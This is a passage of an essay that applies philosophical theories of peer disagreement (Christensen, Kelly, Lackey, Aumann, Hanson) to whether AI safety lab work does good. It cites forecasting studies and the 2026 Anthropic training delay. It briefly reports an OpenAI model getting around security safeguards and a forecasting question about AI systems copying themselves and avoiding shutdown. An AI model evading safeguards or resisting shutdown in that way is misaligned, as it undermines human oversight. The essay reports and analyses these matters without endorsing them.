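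| One community, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two people | 0.73 |
| Two separate communities, with a correlation of 0.1 within each | 0.57 |
| Two separate communities, with a correlation of 0.3 within each | 0.31 |

The critics prevail in the last row because the twenty researchers count as only three people and the six critics as 2.4, and each critic is more confident than each researcher. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) recommends a similar procedure for polarized experts, averaging within each cluster and then taking a weighted average of the results. But it assumes that the clusters are independent. If the researchers and the critics all learned from the same forum and reached opposite conclusions, the second row may be closer to the truth. Grouping people by their verdicts can't settle this, because the answer depends on where their errors come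 from.

Co-authorship roughly indicates who learns from whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used a co-authorship network of 4,564 authors to study how the AI safety and AI ethics communities interact. But co-authorship doesn't reliably show whether people's errors are independent, since co-authors can make different mistakes and strangers can be misled by the same essay.

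Calibrating a rule means comparing many past verdicts with what turned out to be true, then choosing the weights and correlations that would have worked best. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) shows that the number of past cases needed grows exponentially with the number of experts if the experts may be correlated in any way, but that far fewer are enough if they are independent. But there are no settled cases on the long-run effect of AI safety efforts, and people whose errors are independent on narrower forecasts might still make the same error about the value of delay.

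When the correlation between sources is unknown, a cautious person can choose the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff under the worst possible correlation. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) finds that, with two possible states of the world and two possible actions, such a strategy uses a single source and ignores the others. A researcher deciding whether to stay in a job that either helps or harms faces a choice of this form. But the result assumes that the person knows how reliable each source is on its own, and nobody has the track records to know that here. The researcher can still calculate the combined probability under several plausible correlations and report the range. A range from 0.31 to 0.73 would leave open whether the lab probably does good.

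## The case for keeping one's own judgment

All the pooling formulas treat the researcher's 0.75 as one opinion among several. Defenders of steadfast views think it can count for more, so the researcher may sometimes stay at 0.75 after hearing the colleague's 0.25. In each of their arguments, they deny one of the three claims in the Equal Weight View: Defeat (a peer's disagreement is a reason to think you are mistaken), Equal Weight (that reason is as strong as the one your own opinion gives you), or Independence (you may not use the disputed reasoning to discount the peer).

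Christensen's variant of the restaurant case shows why steadfastness appeals to people. You work out the bill on paper, do it again a different way, and then check it several times on a calculator, getting $43 every time. Your friend, who has also been writing and using a calculator, says she keeps getting $45. Many people feel that you should barely lower your confidence in $43. Someone who has spent years thinking about whether their safety work does good may feel the same about their own conclusion when a peer disagrees.

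But this case can be explained without relying on the answer being $43. Two clear-headed people who check a sum that carefully almost never disagree, so something odd must have happened. Perhaps one of you is joking or unwell, and you can rule that out more easily for yourself than for her. Careful people disagree about AI safety all the time, however, so the colleague's 0.25 doesn't suggest that anything odd has happened.

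### Private evidence

Peter van Inwagen denies Defeat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks you may have special evidence in a dispute, or an insight you can't put into words. If your peer lacks it, their disagreement doesn't show that you misjudged anything, since they might well agree with you if they had it.

An AI lab's employee often has evidence that is hard to share. Some of it is confidential, such as a test result that changed a release, and some is hard to put into words, such as a sense of how models behave that comes from years of training them.

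Richard Feldman replies with an example of two people looking out of a window onto a college quad. They have equally good eyesight, and each knows the other is honest. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, and the other sees nobody there. Each can describe what they see, but neither can share the experience itself, so both have private evidence. Feldman thinks both should still become much less confident. Private evidence gives you no advantage unless you have some reason to think yours is better than the other person's.

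A critic of the lab may have private evidence too. Someone who left may remember a meeting at which managers overruled the safety team, and may have promised not to discuss it. Suppose public evidence alone would put both the employee and the critic at even odds that the lab does good. The employee's private evidence triples those odds, raising the probability to 0.75, and the critic's divides them by three, lowering it to 0.25. The employee can't see the critic's evidence but can infer its direction and rough strength from the critic's estimate. If the employee trusts the critic to weigh evidence equally well, the two effects cancel and the employee's estimate returns to 0.5.

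A current employee and a former one each have some reason to trust their own private evidence and some reason to doubt it. The current employee usually has more evidence, and more recent evidence, but it may come mostly from one team, and colleagues who became disillusioned and left are no longer there to add to it. The former employee no longer depends on the company's salary, but may have left because of one unusually bad episode. Some former employees, like Jacob Coxon, were also there for only a few months.

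An employee who defends a lab and a critic who opposes it can both ask whether they would probably have seen the same things if they were wrong about the lab. An employee who saw a test delay a profitable release has good evidence that the lab takes testing seriously, if a lab that tested only for show would rarely delay anything. The sincerity of coworkers is much weaker evidence, because a harmful lab could be full of sincere people. A critic learns little from losing an argument with a manager, since that happens at good companies too, but learns a lot from seeing managers hide a dangerous result.

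Private evidence can therefore justify holding firm on particular questions. The employee is better placed to judge whether tests change releases, but not whether the lab's models make rivals race harder. The lab's total effect depends on both, so neither person can assume that their private evidence is better on the question they disagree about.

### Trust in one's own judgment

Other steadfast philosophers also deny Equal Weight. Richard Foley argues that people can respond to a disagreement only by using their own faculties and opinions. "I am entitled to make what I can of the conflict", he writes, even when others are challenging those faculties. Ralph Wedgwood thinks it is rational to have a basic trust in your own mind that you don't have in other people's. As Christensen reports the argument, your own experiences and intuitions can guide you directly, whereas another person's can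 guide you only through your beliefs about them. David Enoch also appeals to self-trust. Such philosophers therefore reject the comparison with thermometers.

The researcher finds their own reasons for 0.75 vivid but knows the colleague's reasons only secondhand. Christensen accepts this difference but doubts that it justifies giving one's own view more weight. The researcher also believes that the colleague is a peer and knows that the colleague said 0.25, and can take both seriously without stepping outside their own point of view. Before the two compared notes, the researcher could have predicted that if they disagreed, each would find their own reasons more vivid. So the vividness isn't evidence about which of them made the mistake.

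Self-trust may also permit too much. If it lets the researcher keep their view when a peer disagrees, it seems to let a novice do the same when an expert disagrees. Someone in their first week at a lab could then dismiss a historian who had studied arms races for thirty years.

Alvin Plantinga makes a related argument against Defeat. He says people are fallible whatever they do, so the best they can do is believe what still seems true to them after considering the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. One line still looks longer after you have measured both, but you shouldn't still believe that it is. After every conversation, the researcher may still feel that the tests do good and the colleague that they do harm, so the persistence of the feeling can't show which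 of them is right.

### Evidence that allows more than one answer

Permissivists believe that the same evidence can make more than one level of confidence in a claim rational, so they reject the uniqueness thesis, which holds that only one level is ever rational. Many philosophers think Defeat depends on this thesis, because if both peers can be rational, their disagreement needn't mean that either has made a mistake.

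In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) imagines that your credence is 0.7 and that a peer with the same evidence has a slightly lower one. Both credences are reasonable, and each of you would have said so all along. It seems odd that either of you should have to change your credence merely because you have met. Kelly adds that uniqueness, in Bayesian terms, means that only one set of starting probabilities is rational, which is too strict even for most Bayesians who think some starting points are unreasonable.

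The researcher and the colleague are much further apart than this. Their odds, 3 to 1 for and 3 to 1 against, differ by a factor of nine. Suppose both take the evidence to double the odds that the work helps. The researcher must then have started at 3 to 2 in favor, a probability of 0.6, and the colleague at 6 to 1 against, a probability of about 0.14. To excuse them both, a permissivist must say that both starting points are reasonable.

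The case for keeping one's own judgment is most plausible where little evidence constrains people's views, such as on how far to trust theoretical arguments about systems that nobody has built. It is much less plausible on whether testing has delayed releases, because a few years of records should bring reasonable people closer together.

Even if several credences are rational, a wide disagreement may mean that someone is outside the reasonable range, and the researcher can't simply assume that it is the colleague. Christensen argues that a permissive view still creates some pressure to conciliate if it limits the range of rational credences. A researcher who uses permissivism to justify staying at 0.75 must also accept that 0.25 may be just as reasonable, which is uncomfortable when the disagreement is about whether one's own job does harm.

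### Getting the evidence right

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, denies that peers who disagree are in the same position. They may be equally intelligent and well informed, but if only one has weighed the evidence correctly, that is a relevant difference between them, and that person may keep their view. This is called the right reasons view. It rejects Independence because it allows the disputed reasoning to help settle whose view to favor. Kelly points out that two chess players of equal skill don't always draw. Similarly, the researcher can think that the colleague made a mistake this time and still regard the colleague as a peer.

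Kelly also offers an argument against Defeat, though he doesn't consider it decisive. An insurance company charges teenagers more because they drive more recklessly on average. If it knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, it would no longer need to consider the driver's age. Likewise, the colleague's opinion is useful to a researcher who hasn't seen the evidence behind it. But if the researcher has already weighed that evidence, giving weight to the opinion as well may count the evidence twice. Defenders of the Equal Weight View reply that a forensic expert's conclusion can strengthen a case even for someone who has seen all the forensic evidence, because that person may not know what the evidence supports.

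The paper also warns against giving much weight to how many people happen to disagree. If a tyrant killed everyone on one side of a philosophical dispute, the arguments for that side would be no weaker. Likewise, if critics of AI safety tend to leave the field, agreement among those who stay is poor evidence that the critics were wrong.

Michael Titelbaum has since defended the right reasons view by arguing that a false belief about what rationality requires is itself irrational. On this view, if the researcher's 0.75 was the correct response to the evidence, misleading information about other people's opinions cannot make it irrational.

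But the researcher would find the view hard to use. If the shared evidence supports 0.75, the researcher should keep that estimate and the colleague should adopt it, and the reverse holds if the evidence supports 0.25. Each could accept this, sincerely conclude that they had weighed the evidence correctly, and change nothing. In the earlier paper, Kelly accepted that it is often hard to know who judged the evidence better, and remarked that "life is difficult". Many philosophers also think that both friends at the restaurant should become less confident, even if one of them did the sum correctly.

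Kelly later gave up the view. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and is rightly almost certain of it. She shows the proof to one colleague after another, making sure they don't influence each other, and all of them tell her it is unsound. They are wrong, but she would be unreasonable to stay almost certain. Kelly argues that the first colleague's verdict must therefore lower her confidence somewhat. If she could ignore it completely, she would be just as confident when she met the second colleague, and could ignore that verdict and every later one too.

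### Lackey on well-supported beliefs

Jennifer Lackey (2008) argues in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance* that disagreement matters in some cases and hardly at all in others. She thinks its force depends mainly on how much justified confidence you had beforehand and what you know about your own situation.

In Lackey's best-known example, she and her colleague Harry are counting how many people from their department will attend a conference. Two are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday, so she says there will be four, since 2 + 2 = 4. Harry replies that 2 + 2 does not equal 4. Lackey thinks she should become less sure of Harry, not of the sum, because her belief was so well justified that the best explanation is that something has gone wrong with him. She also has what she calls personal information. For instance, she knows that she isn't exhausted or suffering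 side effects from medication, and she knows less about Harry's condition. Her view rejects Independence because it lets her confidence in the disputed sum help justify trusting Harry less.

Lackey agrees with conciliationists about the ordinary restaurant case, where one quick mental calculation gives only modest justification. But Besong explains in *Disagreeing with Confidence* that Lackey lets you keep your own judgment when a peer disagrees about a mathematical certainty, and also about matters such as where to find a restaurant you have been visiting for 15 years.

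Christensen's lottery case is a counterexample to the idea that high justified confidence is enough to dismiss a peer's disagreement. Your friend has one of a million lottery tickets. Each ticket has three numbers printed on it, and their sum is the number entered in the draw. You add them in your head, see that the total isn't the winning number, and become even surer that the ticket lost. Then your friend adds them and says, "I won!" You had excellent reason to be extremely confident, but that doesn't justify simply deciding that your friend can't add.

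Rough arithmetic shows how far your confidence might have to fall. Suppose you and your friend each get one sum in a hundred wrong, and a wrong total is equally likely to be any of a million numbers. If the ticket won, a one-in-a-million event happened and you added wrongly. If it lost, your friend added wrongly and hit the winning number by chance, which is also a one-in-a-million coincidence. The two explanations are about equally likely, so your confidence that the ticket lost should fall from 99.9999 percent to about 50 percent, assuming your friend isn't joking. In Harry's case, you could not easily have made a comparable mistake.

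Besong objects that personal information is too easy to come by. In one of his examples, Keith sees a man he recognizes as his student Tom steal a library book. Keith calls out Tom's name and the man runs away. Keith's colleague Terence then says that Tom has an identical twin and had told him he would be at a conference thousands of miles away. Keith was justifiably very confident at first, and he knows more about his own state of mind than about Terence's. On a strong reading of Lackey's view, he may therefore stay just as confident, which Besong thinks is dogmatic. Weaker versions avoid this result by adding a requirement, but Besong complains that they don't make clear what it is.

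On Lackey's view, people can hold on to some specific beliefs about AI safety when others disagree. An employee who attended the meeting where managers postponed a release because of a test result can hold firm against a critic who insists that no release was ever postponed. But the researcher's 0.75 is a judgment about a total effect that nobody has observed, and it depends on guesses about rivals, investors and the difficulty of alignment. This belief about whether the work is net positive is weakly justified, so on Lackey's view the researcher should still move a good way toward the colleague's estimate. A critic who is at 0.25 for similar reasons has no stronger grounds for holding firm than the researcher does.

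Lackey's view is also easy to abuse, because people who feel certain tend to think their certainty is justified. A critic who puts the chance that a lab does good at 0.01 can't dismiss its employees' views just by pointing to that number. Whether the critic can dismiss them depends on how strong the critic's reasons were before the disagreement.

### Kelly's total evidence view

After abandoning the right reasons view, Kelly developed the total evidence view, which holds that the rational credence depends on both the original evidence and what people's opinions reveal about it. Neither always outweighs the other.

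Kelly's main case against the Equal Weight View involves two peers who share a complicated body of evidence that supports a credence of 0.3. Both badly misread it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They then meet and split the difference at 0.8. If the Equal Weight View makes 0.8 rational, they have turned a pair of mistakes into a rational belief just by comparing them, which Kelly thinks is far too easy.

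Conciliationists can give the same two replies they gave to Kelly's complaint that they ignore the evidence. They can say that 0.8 is rational, since a reliable judge's opinion is evidence even when it is misleading. Or they can say, as Christensen does, that splitting the difference was the right response to the disagreement but didn't repair the earlier mistakes.

Kelly accepts the first reply when many people are involved, but he doesn't think two are enough. If many reliable people independently made the same mistake, it would be reasonable for them all to believe the result once they had compared notes. He answers the second reply with an example in which one peer correctly reads the evidence as supporting a credence of 0.2, while the other wrongly arrives at 0.8. They meet and both move to 0.5. They now have the same evidence and the same credence, yet on Christensen's account only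 one of them is fully rational, which Kelly finds hard to believe.

In *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, Stewart Cohen argues that conciliationists don't have to ignore any evidence, because giving a peer's view equal weight is a way of responding to one's total evidence. He defends this fully for people whose original credence was correct, but concedes that Kelly's objections complicate matters for people who misjudged the evidence.

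Kelly doesn't give a formula for combining evidence with opinions, but a simple one shows how the balance can shift. Suppose the original evidence supports 0.3 and deserves as much weight as two people's opinions. If the two peers are at 0.7 and 0.9, the weighted average is (2 × 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.9)/4 = 0.55, well below the peers' own average of 0.8. With twenty independent peers who average 0.8, it rises to 0.75 because their opinions far outweigh the evidence. If those twenty learned from the same sources and count as only three independent people, it falls to 0.6.

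On Kelly's view, it matters a great deal whether people formed their opinions independently. He cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost all of his generation who studied at Oxford accepted a certain distinction about language, while most who studied at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. Both groups had mostly learned their views from their teachers, so the number of people on each side was poor evidence of which side was right. If safety researchers learn one view of the leading labs in one city and a different view in another, the number on each side may depend more on where people trained than on what the labs are like.

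Elga's horse-race argument doesn't refute Kelly's view, because it applies to people who always give their own opinions a fixed amount of extra weight, which Kelly doesn't allow. The researcher's evidence will justify sometimes keeping their opinion and sometimes moving most of the way to the colleague's.

How far the researcher should move then depends on the strength of the first-order evidence. Suppose the researcher has records of ten releases, and tests clearly changed the plans for eight. If the colleague doubts that tests ever change plans, the researcher should hardly move. The evidence that tests do good overall is much weaker, because it also has to cover false reassurance, faster product launches and the reactions of rivals. On that question the colleague's opinion makes up a larger share of the total evidence, so Kelly's view comes closer to Equal Weight. A researcher who wants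 to stay near 0.75 would do better to look for evidence on those points than to find another ten colleagues who agree.

Kelly's view gives an inexperienced reasoner less help than Lackey's does. The researcher may wrongly believe that the first-order case is strong, and no formula will reveal the error. Conciliationists see this as a reason to prefer a rule that people can apply without knowing who has judged the evidence correctly. Kelly thinks such a rule is simple because it leaves out something that matters.

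### Yudkowsky against modesty

The best-known attack on deference within AI safety is *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues against "modest epistemology", which is roughly the policy of hardly ever trusting your own reasoning over that of experts, or of people who seem as capable as you.

Yudkowsky argues that whether you should expect to outdo a consensus depends on what produced it. The price of a widely traded stock is hard to beat because anyone who notices an error can make money by correcting it. Many institutions lack this mechanism. The people in charge may gain nothing by being right, the people who know better may have no way to convince them, or several groups may have to change at once. An outsider can then spot a mistake without being smarter than the people who made it.

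One of Yudkowsky's examples is the Bank of Japan. He agreed with economists who thought that its monetary policy was much too tight and was greatly reducing the country's growth. He argues that even as an amateur he didn't have to defer to the central bank, because its officials had little to gain personally from getting the answer right. The bank later loosened its policy, and he regards the economic improvement that followed as support for his judgment. He advises people to spend most of their time thinking about the subject itself instead of their own standing, and to make predictions and bets to find out where they can trust themselves.

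Both sides of the dispute over AI safety can use this argument. A critic can say that agreement inside a lab is unlike a stock price, because employees aren't rewarded for showing that their employer does harm. An employee can say the same of agreement on a critics' forum, where nobody loses money by being too pessimistic. The argument gives a reason to defer less to either group's consensus, but it doesn't show which group is right.

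Defenders of modesty can accept much of this. Lewis, who defended modesty in the same year, asks people who trust themselves over others to explain why they are better placed, and bad incentives on the other side can be part of the answer. Independence allows this reason because it doesn't depend on the disputed conclusion. In the Japanese case, Yudkowsky was choosing between economists who already disagreed, so he also had experts on his side. The example shows that an outsider can sometimes choose well between experts, but it gives much less support to holding out against a careful colleague who has already allowed for the same bad incentives.

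A single success is also weak evidence for a general policy, because people remember the times they were right against the experts better than the times they were wrong. Yudkowsky's own advice about predictions and bets is a good remedy, but it works only for questions that get settled, such as how companies behave. Whether AI safety work is net positive hasn't been settled yet.

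## Why sharing evidence has not ended the disagreement

Conciliationists and steadfast philosophers agree that people in a dispute should compare their evidence first. The researcher and the colleague have done that, and their probabilities are still 0.75 and 0.25. According to a well-known theorem, two perfectly rational people can't disagree like this if they started with the same probabilities and know each other's current ones.

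### Aumann's theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people who revise their credences by Bayes' rule must have equal credences in a claim if two conditions hold. The first is that they have common priors, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities before either had any particular evidence. The second is that their present credences in the claim are common knowledge, so that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. The result holds even if each person has evidence that the other has never seen.

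For example, someone draws one of nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, and Nora and Paul consider the claim that it is a 3 or a 4. Nora learns only whether the card is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and Paul learns only whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. The card is a 1, so Nora's credence in the claim is 1/3 and Paul's is 1/2.

They tell each other only these figures. Paul stays at 1/2 at first, because Nora would also have said 1/3 if her range had been 4–6. Nora then hears Paul's 1/2 and repeats her 1/3. If her range had been 4–6, she would have learned from Paul's figure that the card was the 4 and become certain of the claim. Paul can therefore rule out the 4, and he moves to 1/3. They now agree on Nora's figure rather than the average, without having revealed their ranges.

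The general proof has the same ingredients. Suppose it is common knowledge that Nora's credence is *p* and Paul's is *q*.

1. Take every possibility that their common knowledge leaves open.
2. Nora's evidence sorts these possibilities into groups, and she knows which group contains the truth. Her credence must be *p* in every group, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge that it is *p*.
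3. The claim's probability over all the open possibilities is a weighted average of its probabilities in the groups. Each of those is *p*, so the average is *p*.
4. The same reasoning about Paul's groups gives *q*.
5. Nora and Paul started with the same probabilities and are considering the same possibilities, so there is only one such average, and *p* = *q*.

The last step depends on the common prior. If Paul had started out believing that the dealer draws the 3 twice as often as any other card, his first figure would be 3/5, and it would fall only to 1/2 once he learned that the card is a 1, 2 or 3. Nora would stay at 1/3, and further talk about the card would never lead them to agree.

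Agreement also doesn't mean that people have used all their evidence. If Nora and Paul each toss a coin in private, both will put the chance that the coins match at 1/2. They agree, but they could settle the question by showing each other the coins.

### The condition that fails

The researcher and the colleague have told each other their credences, so the common knowledge condition nearly holds for them. It holds less well across the field, because many people never state a number, and a critic who suspects that salary has swayed an employee's judgment won't treat the employee's 0.75 as a rational response to evidence.

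The bigger problem is the assumption of common priors, meaning that both colleagues started with the same probabilities. They share their evidence and still disagree, so unless at least one of them has misjudged it, they must have started with different probabilities.

A difference in starting points need not last. Suppose the two find new evidence that both consider 100 times as likely if the work helps as if it harms. The researcher would rise from 0.75 to 0.997 and the colleague from 0.25 to 0.97. But priors also cover what a person expects to see if the work helps and what they expect to see if it harms. If the two have different expectations, the same evidence can move them in opposite directions.

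Philosophers and economists disagree about whether rational people can have different priors. The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people's probabilities should differ only when their information does, because people with no information have no reason to assign different probabilities. Permissivists answer that the laws of probability only require a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other, and that nobody has found a rule for choosing a single correct prior.

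Robin Hanson's *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) challenges the permissive answer by arguing that rational people can keep different priors only if they also disagree about how those priors arose. Each might think, for instance, that their own training was more responsive to the truth. But suppose the researcher is optimistic about labs because their first job happened to be among optimists, and the colleague is pessimistic because theirs happened to be among pessimists. If both accept that chance assigned the jobs, neither can easily maintain that their own prior is the better guide.

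One objection is that any judgment about where a prior came from itself relies on a prior, so nobody can check all their starting points at once. This limits Hanson's argument but doesn't defeat it in ordinary cases. A researcher who can trace their optimism to where they happened to work has a reason to hold it less firmly, whichever theory of priors is right.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

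In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tested whether long discussion could bring two opposed groups closer to agreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results. The 22 participants were evenly divided between a concerned group of experts on AI or on threats to humanity's survival, and a skeptical group made up mostly of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. Researchers call this an adversarial collaboration, because opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

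| Group | Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

Both groups moved only slightly toward each other. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the skeptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

The institute found little sign that the groups had misunderstood or failed to engage with each other. The groups also did not differ much about what would happen by 2030. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the disagreement was whether, before 2030, independent testers would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' own estimates implied that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

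Most of the remaining disagreement concerned the longer run and the groups' general outlooks. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly and wanted strong evidence before accepting an extraordinary prediction. The concerned group thought it more natural to expect trouble from building systems more capable than people. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the skeptics putting the chance of severe harm from AI at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent. The disagreement looks like a difference in priors, although a study of this kind can't rule out that one group was reasoning badly.

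The collaboration collected estimates of the probability of catastrophe, not views on whether safety work is net positive. Someone who puts that probability at 20 percent might think that safety-focused labs are lowering the risk or that they are a main cause of it. The researcher and the colleague could therefore both belong to the concerned group. The estimates also date from 2023, and the participants may have changed their minds as AI advanced.

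### Familiarity and concern

A simpler explanation for lasting disagreement is that one side doesn't know the other's arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for evidence of this in a survey of 111 AI experts. Two-thirds were academics, and only about ten worked on AI safety.

The experts' answers formed two clusters. Experts in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Experts in the other cluster saw advanced AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. They were also more likely to want AGI to arrive later.

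Many of the experts surveyed knew little about the ideas behind the concern. Only 21 percent had at least a fair knowledge of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. The survey also covered scalable oversight, or methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew this concept at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

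Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But familiarity correlated only weakly with the main beliefs about risk. The correlations were never stronger than 0.3, so familiarity accounted for at most about 9 percent of the variation in any of those beliefs. Familiarity may also be a result of worry rather than its cause, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers knew less than the others about some standard machine learning concepts, so a skeptic could argue that the worried experts need to read more.

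In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to show that the readings had any effect. A short reading is a weak test of what years of familiarity with the arguments might do, but the result gives little support to the idea that explaining them will reduce disagreement.

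About 10 percent of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been the most likely to do so. A survey like this also can't be used to tell which cluster is right. The survey item closest to the dispute over safety work was the statement that such work "often slows important progress and wastes time", and 17 percent agreed with it. That statement doesn't cover the objection that safety-focused labs speed up a dangerous race. Critics who hold that view mostly belong in Field's second cluster, along with many of the people who work at those labs, and they know the literature very well.

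### Six weeks or three days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave both sides the same new evidence. He announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, as quoted in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). No incident had prompted the delay. He called it very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

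The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, a figure the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

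A supporter can read all this as confirmation that a safety-focused lab behaves differently. In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley stressed that the delay was one of several sacrifices, including moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that dozens of technical staff had already moved and that more than 100 others were following. RogerDearnaley also defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether, arguing that stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely if the chance of one is 80 percent when Anthropic moves fast and 60 percent when only its rivals do.

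Amodei argues that a careful company can lead its competitors to be more careful too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top" and writes that "our track record validates the overall strategy". A supporter could also cite the essay OpenAI's leaders published on the same day proposing limits of their own, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. But OpenAI had its own reasons for caution, having delayed training in September after one of its models got around security safeguards.

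Critics also took the announcement as confirmation of their view. Another commenter on LessWrong, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway, which would make the announcement safety-washing. Jacob Young replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on such a public deception. There is also some evidence that Anthropic didn't make up a delay for the announcement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) had reported eleven days earlier that the company's share prospectus disclosed a delay in pretraining for security reasons, possibly the same delay.

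Other critics accept that Amodei is sincere but object that he is doing far too little. In the same essay, Amodei promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that over six generations of models, this would add at most 84 days before a likely catastrophe, and he wants the company to stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of Amodei's proposals for legislation but considers the safety standard Anthropic is pulling its rivals toward "woefully inadequate". He also thinks Anthropic's example draws them into a race to superintelligence.

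Even people using the same model describe its results differently. Lifland calls the 14-day promise "non-negligible" because keeping it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They stress that this is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped slowing down might provide.

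The stock market's reaction also fits both accounts. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's shares closed up 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. A supporter can say that investors reward caution, as the Race to the Top requires, while a critic can say that investors would be unlikely to welcome a delay that cost the company much. Neither can show that the announcement caused the whole rise.

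Both sides can also use the estimate of 2 to 3 days. A critic can take it to mean that Anthropic's most visible act of restraint barely slowed progress. A supporter can answer that Amodei's stated aim was to gain time for security and alignment work, and that six weeks of that work is well worth three days of lost progress.

Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence can widen a disagreement if people interpret it differently. Suppose a supporter puts the probability that Anthropic is net positive at 0.75, a critic puts it at 0.25, and both learn that the company has briefly delayed training. The supporter thinks a helpful lab would be three times as likely as a harmful one to delay training, and raises the probability to 0.9. The critic thinks a harmful lab would be twice as likely as a helpful one to offer such a small delay instead of a real halt, and lowers it to 0.14. The gap between them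 has grown from 0.5 to 0.76.

The supporter compared what Anthropic did with carrying on as planned, and the critic compared it with stopping. The full evidence is that Anthropic delayed one stage of training, kept doing research and declined to stop. A sincere company would probably do this whether its total effect was good or bad, since the main charge against Anthropic is that it makes its rivals race, not that its leaders are lying. The delay should therefore change both people's views only a little, unless they doubted the company's sincerity.

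Later events could be more informative. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. Rivals may copy the delay, ignore it or use it to get ahead. The supporter and the critic could each write down beforehand how likely they think these outcomes are if Anthropic helps, and how likely if it harms. They would then at least find out whether they disagree about the company or about what would count as evidence.

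## Even odds, suspended judgment and ranges of probability

Suppose the researcher gives the colleague's view as much weight as their own and no longer thinks the work probably helps. The researcher could then be in one of three states of mind. They might have a precise credence of 0.5, treating help and harm as equally likely. They might suspend judgment, neither believing nor disbelieving that the work is net positive. Or they might have an imprecise credence, which is a range or set of probabilities, such as 0.25 to 0.75.

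### A fair coin and an unknown coin

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* uses two coins to show why a single number may not be enough. You know one coin is fair and have watched it land heads in about half of 100 tosses, but you know nothing about the other. Many people would put the chance of heads at 0.5 for both, though only the fair coin's 0.5 rests on evidence. Defenders of imprecise credences keep 0.5 for the fair coin and use the range from 0 to 1 for the unknown one. This helps explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the fair coin.

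In some cases, even a probability of 0.5 looks arbitrary. Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No particular number seems right for the chance that the next object will be toothpaste. Judging whether an AI lab's total effect is positive is more like guessing the next object from the bag than predicting the toss of a fair coin.

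A small piece of good news raises a credence of exactly 0.5 above even odds, but it can leave a range that still includes 0.5. Suppose the researcher learns that a rival lab has copied one of their tests, and thinks this is 1.2 times as likely if the work helps as if it harms. A credence of 0.5 rises to 0.545, so the researcher now thinks the work probably helps. A range of 0.25 to 0.75 becomes 0.29 to 0.78, which still includes 0.5. To lift the whole range above 0.5, the news would have to be more than three times as likely if the work helps as if it harms.

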